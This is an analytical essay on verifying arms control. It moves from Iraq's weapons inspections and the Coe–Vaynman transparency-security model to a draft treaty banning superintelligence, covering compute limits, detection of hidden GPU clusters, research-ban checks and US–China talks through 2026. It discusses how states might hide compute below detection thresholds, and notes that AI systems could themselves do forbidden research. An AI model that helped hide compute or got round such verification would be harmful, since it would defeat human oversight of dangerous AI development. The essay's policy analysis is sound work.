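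Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, thought the sanctions would last three years at most. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), he expected inspectors to make a few visits, certify that Iraq had no banned weapons and leave. Iraq therefore declared part of its missile and chemical programmes and hid the nuclear and biological ones.

The inspectors were much more thorough than Saddam expected. In July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industry, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq kept no adequate record of the destruction, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. A presidential adviser later said the decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait had. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) reports that Saddam also acknowledged the mistake when the FBI questioned him in 2004.

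Iraq had not yet fully disarmed, and those who suspected a covert programme between 1992 and 1994 were right. In those years Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant disguised as a pesticide and animal feed factory.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan after a family feud. Iraqi officials, afraid of what he would reveal, gave the inspectors a mass of documents and blamed him for hiding them. A CIA review called this "a genuine attempt to come clean", according to *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* (Kerr, 2006). But the documents also proved that Iraq had been lying for four years, and the inspectors responded with more intrusive searches. *Cheater’s Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how both further admissions and further denials made it less likely that the sanctions would end.

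The inspectors now investigated the people who had done the hiding, which meant entering security offices and presidential palaces. Iraq obstructed them repeatedly and stopped cooperating altogether in 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

The IAEA concluded in 1999 that it had seen no sign of nuclear weapons in Iraq or of any practical ability to make material for them. However, the Carnegie Endowment notes that every estimate of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons was based on what remained unaccounted for in 1998. This was the difference between what Iraq had once possessed and what it could prove it had destroyed, so gaps in the records were counted as possible weapons.

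### The invasion and the search

In November 2002, with American forces gathering nearby, Iraq accepted a new resolution that gave inspectors access to every site. On 7 December it submitted a 12,000-page declaration that it had no current banned weapons programmes, and senior American officials quickly rejected the declaration, according to the National Security Archive. American intelligence agencies had estimated in October that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons.

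The inspectors did find a missile, the Al Samud II, that exceeded the range limit, and Iraq began destroying its stock in March 2003. On 7 March the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group reported in September 2004. Its main conclusions appear in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the chapters on each type of weapon.

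| Programme | What the group concluded | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart | Whether some later research was meant to preserve skills for a new programme |
| Chemical | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991, with no credible sign of new production | It could not examine all of Iraq's conventional munitions, and found a few old chemical shells |
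| Biological | Weapons destroyed in 1991 and 1992, programme abandoned in late 1995 | Up to 25 bombs unaccounted for, with any contents probably degraded |
| Missiles | Range limit broken, and designs drawn for ranges up to 1,000 kilometres | Whether the longer-range missiles would have carried banned weapons |

Even with an army occupying the country, the group could not trace every bomb. Iraq could never have fully proved that it had disarmed, however willing it was.

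The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. It found no written plan, and inferred his intent from his long record and from what officials had heard or assumed. His former science adviser expected him to restart the programmes but had never heard him say so explicitly. If the group was right, Iraq would have needed monitoring for as long as Saddam ruled, even after a clean inspection.

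### Why Saddam kept inspectors out

Saddam told his FBI interrogator in June 2004 that the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in his refusal to let inspectors return, according to The Spokesman-Review. Iran and Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq.

Saddam's answer may have been a bluff to make Iran think he still had such weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, said that Saddam wanted the world to overestimate Iraq's capability in these weapons (PBS, 2004). Or Saddam may have been hiding ordinary military weaknesses. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam’s Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran* quotes him as believing that inspectors "would have directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage".

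There is little evidence for the better-known explanation, that Iraq was bluffing. The CIA review found no evidence of "a concerted effort to maintain the illusion of WMD" (weapons of mass destruction) aimed at neighbours such as Iran. Iraq also insisted in public for years that it had no such weapons, which would have weakened any bluff. Saddam gave his account as a prisoner, and he had reason to present himself as Iraq's defender against Iran instead of a ruler afraid of his own people.

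Saddam had good grounds for that fear. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes an American campaign in the 1990s to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons from the inspectors, also guarded Saddam, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to conceal weapons work. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would put the government at risk.

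Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. That pattern fits fear of a coup better than a bluff aimed at Iran, because a bluff would have given Iraq just as much reason to block visits to chemical plants and army depots. But a government that still had banned weapons would also have kept inspectors out of the office that hid them. Inspectors who were refused entry could not tell which motive was behind the refusal.

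Iraq might have struggled to disclose everything even if Saddam had wanted to. Braut-Hegghammer stresses that Saddam could not fully control the officials who carried out his policy. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) describes how he preferred to give orders orally. His subordinates were too frightened to bring him bad news. At least two uranium enrichment scientists kept documents and equipment, apparently on their own initiative.

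The reward for disclosure was also doubtful. The Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 made it American policy to remove Saddam from power, according to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*. If Washington was going to keep up the pressure until he fell, opening the palaces would have endangered him and gained him little.

### A model of the transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman turned this predicament into a general theory of why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides could save money by avoiding an arms race. A state can remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival inspect its weapons, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the rival may learn too much from the inspection.

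In the model, state A wants to prevent state B from arming. In each period, A can take a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or it can offer B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and may then invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. If A catches B, or B's new weapons appear, the deal ends.

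Let S be what the two sides save by having a deal, and D be how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λD − k.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose if cheating ends the deal, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. This resembles the basic deterrence condition, except that the punishment is losing a valuable deal.

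Suppose each attempt to get the weapons costs B 0.8 and has a 10 percent chance of success per period. The weapons would be worth 40 to B, and the deal saves it 5. B's expected gain from cheating is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. Cheating ends the deal if it succeeds or is detected, so if A detects 60 percent of failed attempts, the chance that the deal ends is 64 percent and B's expected loss is also 3.2. A therefore has to detect at least 60 percent of failed attempts. If B has 100 sites and could hide the work equally well at any of them, A has to see 60.

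The second condition protects B by ensuring that A is not tempted to use what its inspectors learn. B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would again be worth 3.2 to it, so A must leave B at least 3.2 of the 5 that the deal saves and can keep at most 1.8. Suppose every ten sites A visits make an attack on B worth 0.45 more to A. After 40 visits the advantage reaches 1.8, and beyond that A would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

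Assurance therefore requires 60 sites and safety allows 40. No number of visits meets both conditions, so there is no deal, even though both states would gain from one. (The example ignores the effect of openness on the punishments, which complicates the algebra but does not rescue this deal.)

Changing one assumption at a time shows what would create a window for agreement.

| Change to the example | Visits A needs | Visits B can safely allow |
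|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Satellites can check 25 of the sites | 35 | 40 |
| Each visit reveals half as much of military use | 60 | 80 |
| B's chance of success falls to 5 percent a period | 20 | 84 |
| The deal saves 10 instead of 5 | 25 | 100 |

The more slowly B develops weapons, the more time A has to detect the work and the less B gains by expelling the inspectors. It is also easier to limit a skilled nuclear state to 100 warheads than to none, since a few hidden warheads matter less when both sides already have many.

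Inspectors from a neutral body could reveal less by reporting only whether B was complying. Both states would have to trust that body to report violations and keep everything else secret. The infiltration of UNSCOM gives states good reason to doubt that it would.

The model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, however tempting it was to cheat. A could watch everything, and if B armed anyway, A would be no worse off than without a deal. Coe and Vaynman also prove in an online appendix that a state with no deal keeps inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict rather than to conceal that it is arming. Refusing inspections is therefore poor evidence of whether a state is arming.

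### Where the model fits and where it does not

The theory explains why Iraq and the United States could not agree on inspections, but some of the facts do not fit. In the model, a state without a deal stays closed and builds weapons, whereas Iraq stayed closed without building them, apparently because discovery would have wrecked its campaign to end the sanctions.

The model also assumes that each side understands the other's situation, apart from B's secret investment. Coe and Vaynman themselves find that American officials were largely unaware of how dangerous inspections were for Saddam, and took his resistance as evidence of weapons. Saddam misjudged the Americans as well. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he knew he had no weapons and felt that Washington must know it too, and Russia and France had assured him that they would block military action at the UN. The trade-off explains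 why there was no deal, but the war also required these misjudgements.

Another difficulty is that the model is about weapons a state might build now, while much of the dispute was about weapons Iraq had destroyed in 1991. Inspectors at every site in 2002 could have shown that Iraq was producing nothing, but they could not have recreated the missing records. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that sufficient transparency was possible, but the group worked after Saddam had fallen, when he no longer had a government to protect.

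Some scholars doubt that better inspections would have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the literature into a security school, whose members think the main motive was fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, whose members think it was to preserve and extend American dominance. In an exchange on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro defend the security view, arguing that the American government wanted to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If the hegemony school is right, Saddam could have opened every palace to inspectors and still faced an invasion. But the American government made its public case mainly on weapons, so convincing proof of disarmament would at least have made the war harder to justify to the public.

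Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in other periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not agree to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the naval treaties. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because a minister feared that visitors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard". This case fits the model only approximately, because the danger in the model is that the inspecting state will attack or start an arms race, while Britain worried that France, a friendly country, would stop relying on its promise of protection.

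During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on medium-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

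Coe and Vaynman argue that the new procedures made the trade-off less severe. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. But Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 wanting better relations with the West, so it is hard to tell whether the inspections had become safer or he was more willing to accept the risk.

Older studies treated domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue instead that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a difficult case for this argument. Inspectors had wide access to Iran's nuclear plants, though not routine access to its military bases, and they were still reporting compliance when President Trump withdrew in 2018. He also objected to the agreement's expiry dates and its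 lack of limits on missiles, which more inspections would not have changed.

Agreements can also survive violations that everybody knows about. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty continued, and the two governments negotiated the 1987 missile treaty before they had settled the dispute. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other countries to use them. A state may keep an agreement with another state that cheats if the violation is small or the agreement still provides useful information. In the model, cheating ends the deal once A detects it, which makes agreements look more fragile than they are. The United States could tolerate less cheating from Iraq because it believed that even a few nuclear weapons would transform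 the balance of power.

### Missing a programme and believing in one that has ended

American intelligence first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and later overestimated them. In November 1990 analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no coordinated programme. After the 1991 war they learned that Iraq had one and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. In its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq, a presidential commission concluded that this humbling discovery strongly influenced later estimates.

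The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but analysts mistakenly let the suspicion become a presumption and began to demand evidence that Iraq did not have them. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes matched the size and material of rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rockets as a cover story. Nearly all the intelligence on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

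Some analysts suggested that Saddam might be resisting inspectors for his own safety. That possibility should have made a blocked visit weaker evidence of weapons, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that Iraq is armed, and thinks an armed Iraq would block 95 percent of visits. If a disarmed Iraq would block only 10 percent, a blocked visit raises the probability of weapons to 90 percent. If Saddam's fear would lead a disarmed Iraq to block 80 percent, the probability rises only to 54 percent. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA later blamed its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour through an "Iraqi prism".

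An intelligence agency that has missed one programme will naturally accept weaker evidence for the next, which makes it more likely to believe in one that does not exist. That mistake can do as much harm as missing a real programme. By the end of 2011 the Iraq war had killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

It is harder to convince governments that a state has disarmed than to convince them that it has a secret weapons programme. One defector was enough to persuade Western governments that the Soviet biological weapons programme was real. But when Hussein Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders, few people believed him, because Iraq had hidden so much before and he could not show them weapons that no longer existed.

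## A draft treaty against superintelligence and the search for hidden computing

Under a treaty against superintelligence, every country with large numbers of AI chips would have to convince the others that it was not secretly using its chips to build a system that nobody has ever built. Iraq faced a similar task and could not prove that it had got rid of weapons it once owned.

The 2025 statement called for a prohibition without describing one. One of the most detailed drafts of a treaty to ban superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies its dangers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how a ban could work in practice, while acknowledging that the political will for it does not yet exist.

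### What the draft would require

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and nearly every other country would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors would not have to judge whether an AI meets this definition, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The main limits are compute thresholds, which cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI.

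| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Illegal |
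| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or on one network | Legal only at a declared and monitored site |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the limit in the Sanders-Casar pause. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. An earlier version set the limit at eight, according to Scher's August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* A lower limit leaves less computing outside the treaty but requires inspectors to find more sites, including smaller ones.

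Governments would have 120 days to register every larger cluster. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would watch how they used them and could have them switched off if there was no other way to be sure. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory. Countries could not destroy chips without supervision, and broken ones would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. These rules would prevent a repeat of Saddam Hussein's mistake of destroying weapons without keeping a record.

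A government that suspected a secret site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve inspections by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, the same number the United States demanded for nuclear tests in 1960. If a country had 1,000 buildings that might contain a hidden site, 20 random visits would have a 2 percent chance of including the right one. Inspectors would therefore need information from satellites, spies and informants to decide where to go.

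As a last resort, a country could sabotage a violator's computers, seize its chips or bomb the site. The other parties would promise not to retaliate if the attack was necessary and proportionate. The attacker would need "credible evidence" but not the Council's prior approval. If the attacker was the United States or China, it could veto any finding against itself afterwards. A clause like this could start a war over a programme that does not exist, since the governments that invaded Iraq also thought their evidence was credible.

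### The costs its authors accept

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled it might have unrivalled power.

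That answer fits awkwardly with their belief that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, although the answer would matter if somebody learned how. Ball's fear of an unchecked global authority also applies to the draft. The two governments on the Council could restrain each other, but smaller countries would have little say.

The draft also lets chips stay in use because they are valuable. This weakens the treaty, since a government that left could quickly restart large training runs. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but at a much higher cost.

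### Why the limit would have to fall

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time that N chips need to reach 10^24 operations is therefore

10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × N) seconds.

The smallest forbidden training run would take about 3 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 1,000 chips and 5 years on 16 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that lower-precision arithmetic lets each chip run faster, at about 10^15 operations a second, which cuts the time on 16 chips to 2 years. At either speed, a 16-chip cluster, the largest that could escape registration, would be poorly suited to a forbidden run.

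Hidden computing would become more useful as algorithms improved. The draft relies on an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train when the treaty begins.

| Years after the start | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
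| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 day | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 3 weeks |

To maintain its protection, the treaty would have to lower its training limit at the same rate. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and may be impossible.

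Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

The draft restricts research for this reason. If the restrictions slowed the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the computing needed would fall a hundredfold in about 11 years instead of about 4.

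### Finding chips that nobody has declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three problems: preventing the misuse of registered chips, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect current methods to work for registered chips, because inspectors can cut power to the whole site if in doubt. New chips are also manageable for now, because only a handful of factories can make the essential parts.

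Enforcement is likely to fail first on undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, who introduced the term "enforcement breaking point", put that point for satellites at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Very good, and still fair if the owner is hiding it |
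| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Good, but uncertain if the owner is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9 to 10 months | Poor from satellites |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out that a government is hiding a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin, since it comes from one public analysis of satellite pictures. In that analysis, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

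Sales records help narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If gathered in one place, 1 percent of those could perform 10^24 operations in 3 days.

Many of the missing chips may belong to small companies or no longer work. But suspicious governments could treat them as possible evidence of hidden data centres, as American analysts did with the gaps in Iraq's weapons records.

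A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a maximum for training, from 10^24 operations in the draft treaty to 10^27 in two others. Reaching 10^27 would take 10,000 chips about 8 years, so a violator who wanted to finish sooner would need a site big enough to be conspicuous. However, the higher limit would also let companies legally use 1,000 times as much computing. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need, so a limit that inspectors can easily enforce may be too high to prevent one.

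Records from the electricity grid may reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and that detailed grid data can often expose a load of that size. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, has used grid data to look for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the company cut annual theft by more than 80 percent.

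For sites that the data do not single out, Parshall calculated how many random inspections the United States would need for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one part of a secret network within two years. A network of 16-chip sites training a model with 10^26 operations would require fewer than 3,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^25 operations needs fewer sites, so finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. The draft treaty's limit is lower still, at 10^24 operations, and random visits would be a very expensive way to enforce it.

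These estimates assume that inspectors can trust the grid data. That is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies, but a government with a covert programme could control the records that foreign inspectors see. Grid monitoring is therefore more useful for detecting private violators than for detecting the secret state programmes that rival governments would fear.

### Checking a ban on research

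Research is harder to observe than a data centre. Scher said in the 2025 talk that checking the research ban was one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and software that checks a company's code for forbidden work.

The main difficulty is that developing a good idea may take very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too few for any known method to detect reliably. However, an idea that works in a small experiment can fail in a large model, so researchers who want to be sure need more computing and become easier to detect.

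The number of people involved is more encouraging. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable systems. If their work became a crime, most would probably stop, and investors would withdraw. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The remaining researchers would be the most determined, or would work for a government that protected them.

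Whistleblowers could matter more than any instrument. In the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme, a defector revealed what satellites had not. The draft would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. It assumes that governments will adopt such a treaty only when fear of superintelligence is widespread, and some people inside a secret project would presumably share it.

AI systems could undermine this approach by doing the research themselves. They are easy to copy and don't need asylum. In 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so they saw little danger in letting people run them. That assumption now looks doubtful, because METR has found that AI's contribution to research is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Inspectors would now have to check what existing models were working on as well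 as whether anyone was training new ones, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

### Technology with civilian and military uses

Some political scientists doubt that governments can control AI by treaty. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily an observer can distinguish the military uses of 24 military technologies from their civilian uses. They also studied how deeply each technology is built into the economy and the armed forces, because an inspector who examines a widely used technology will learn about much else.

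Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's wider defences, and most states have let them in. Civilian and military satellites are also hard to tell apart, but satellites are widely used. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. The talks failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

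Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and place AI in it. Their argument is strongest for a treaty that bans military AI but allows civilian AI, because the two can run on the same chips and use nearly the same software. The draft avoids that problem by limiting all large training runs, whoever conducts them, but it gives up civilian benefits that a narrower ban would preserve.

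Inspections under the draft could still expose secrets, the same transparency-security trade-off that kept inspectors out of Saddam's palaces. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run their own large data centres. The draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes the draft easier for governments to accept but weakens inspection where a covert programme would be most likely.

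Better technology may not resolve this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Inspectors would still need data on chips, electricity and workloads. AI could help them detect an undeclared run, but it could also help them infer how fast a laboratory works or which sites support the military. A government that feared this might release less data, and its rival would then become more suspicious and demand more access. Daley suggests designing each check to show only whether a country is complying, and letting that country see what the inspectors collected. Nobody has shown that these measures would work against a hostile government.

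As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit how countries use AI instead of what they build. A ban on AI attacks against power grids, for example, would not require access to laboratories. They acknowledge that other countries could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for most uses of AI, but it would not protect against a system that could destroy humanity the first time it was used.

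### Would a ban move the work into secret programmes?

A common objection to a ban is that it would only move the work from companies the public can watch into secret state programmes. The objection assumes that governments see superintelligence as a prize, that they expect rivals to cheat, that a secret programme could do what companies do openly, and that the result would be worse than having no ban.

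Some governments probably do expect superintelligence to give them a decisive and lasting lead, and Daley notes that such a country would have little reason to join even a limited monitoring agreement. Supporters of a ban reply that no country would gain such a lead. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that believed this would have no reason to violate a ban.

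The reply is sound for a government that is nearly certain of disaster, but a less certain one might go ahead. Suppose its leader values success at 100 and counts the destruction of the country as a loss of 1,000. If the leader puts the risk of destruction at 5 percent, the expected value of going ahead is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. At 20 percent, it is −120. Two governments could therefore read the same evidence, differ moderately about the odds and make opposite choices. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that some leaders may believe the odds are favourable, and proposes that the other powers threaten them with force.

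A leader who fears superintelligence may still build it if a rival will do so anyway, because holding back would not remove the danger. The heads of two AI companies have described a similar dilemma. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). These offers were easy to make, and both companies kept building. But if the offers are sincere, the obstacle is doubt about what others will do, and verification could reduce that doubt.

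History is less clear about how much suspicion matters. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume the other is hiding chips. Mutual suspicion probably did not cause the Soviet biological weapons programme, and it did not restart the American one. But the United States could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government might feel less secure if it thought the first country with superintelligence could overpower all the others.

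A secret programme would find it hard to match the companies. A hidden site of 100,000 chips would have about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. It would also have no customers to pay for it and fewer people to recruit from. But if the ban had stopped everyone else, the programme would not have to keep up with them. Its chips could perform 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft's limit, in less than ten months. Secret work would be slower than today's open competition, but it could still succeed eventually.

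A secret programme might also be more dangerous than open development. Secrecy protected the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who might have objected to it, and a hidden AI project would have few outsiders checking its safety. A ban could still reduce the overall danger by making superintelligence less likely to be built. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is built openly and a 40 percent chance if it is built in secret. If companies would be sure to build it without a ban, the ban reduces the danger as long as a secret programme has less than a 50 percent chance of success. These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of a war over a suspected site.

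A ban would give some governments a reason to work in secret. The objection that it would do nothing else is overstated, because companies that would have to obey the law now have most of the chips, money and researchers. The remaining danger would depend largely on whether inspectors could find hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips before anyone finished training a model there. Daley points out that finding a model after someone has trained and copied it is too late to serve as a warning.

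### What governments had said by December 2026

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for the United States to coordinate an AI slowdown with China. Neither government was interested, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). President Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". In China the proposal looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

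Officials from the two countries had nonetheless just held a dialogue on AI, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September. That day, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted restrictions, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in China's account of the meeting, the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

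The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The US had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

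This is the kind of limit on behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe recommend, but it would be unusually hard to check. An observer who sees a missile land cannot tell whether a person approved the strike or how carefully that person considered it. The understanding also has little to do with superintelligence, since a company could train a superintelligent system without any military decision.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The independent checks could serve as verification, depending on who carried them out and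 whether a government could refuse them. The proposal does not include a ban on superintelligence, and Burnham's government has declined to support the British bill that does.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The two governments would then warn each other about large training runs, and only later agree on limits and inspections. By December 2026, the two governments had at most begun the first step.

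They could start testing verification methods before they agree on what to limit. Daley recommends joint technical trials, and cites the scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the 1996 nuclear test ban. There would be much less time to do this for AI, because if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given system will fall by a factor of more than three billion in 20 years.
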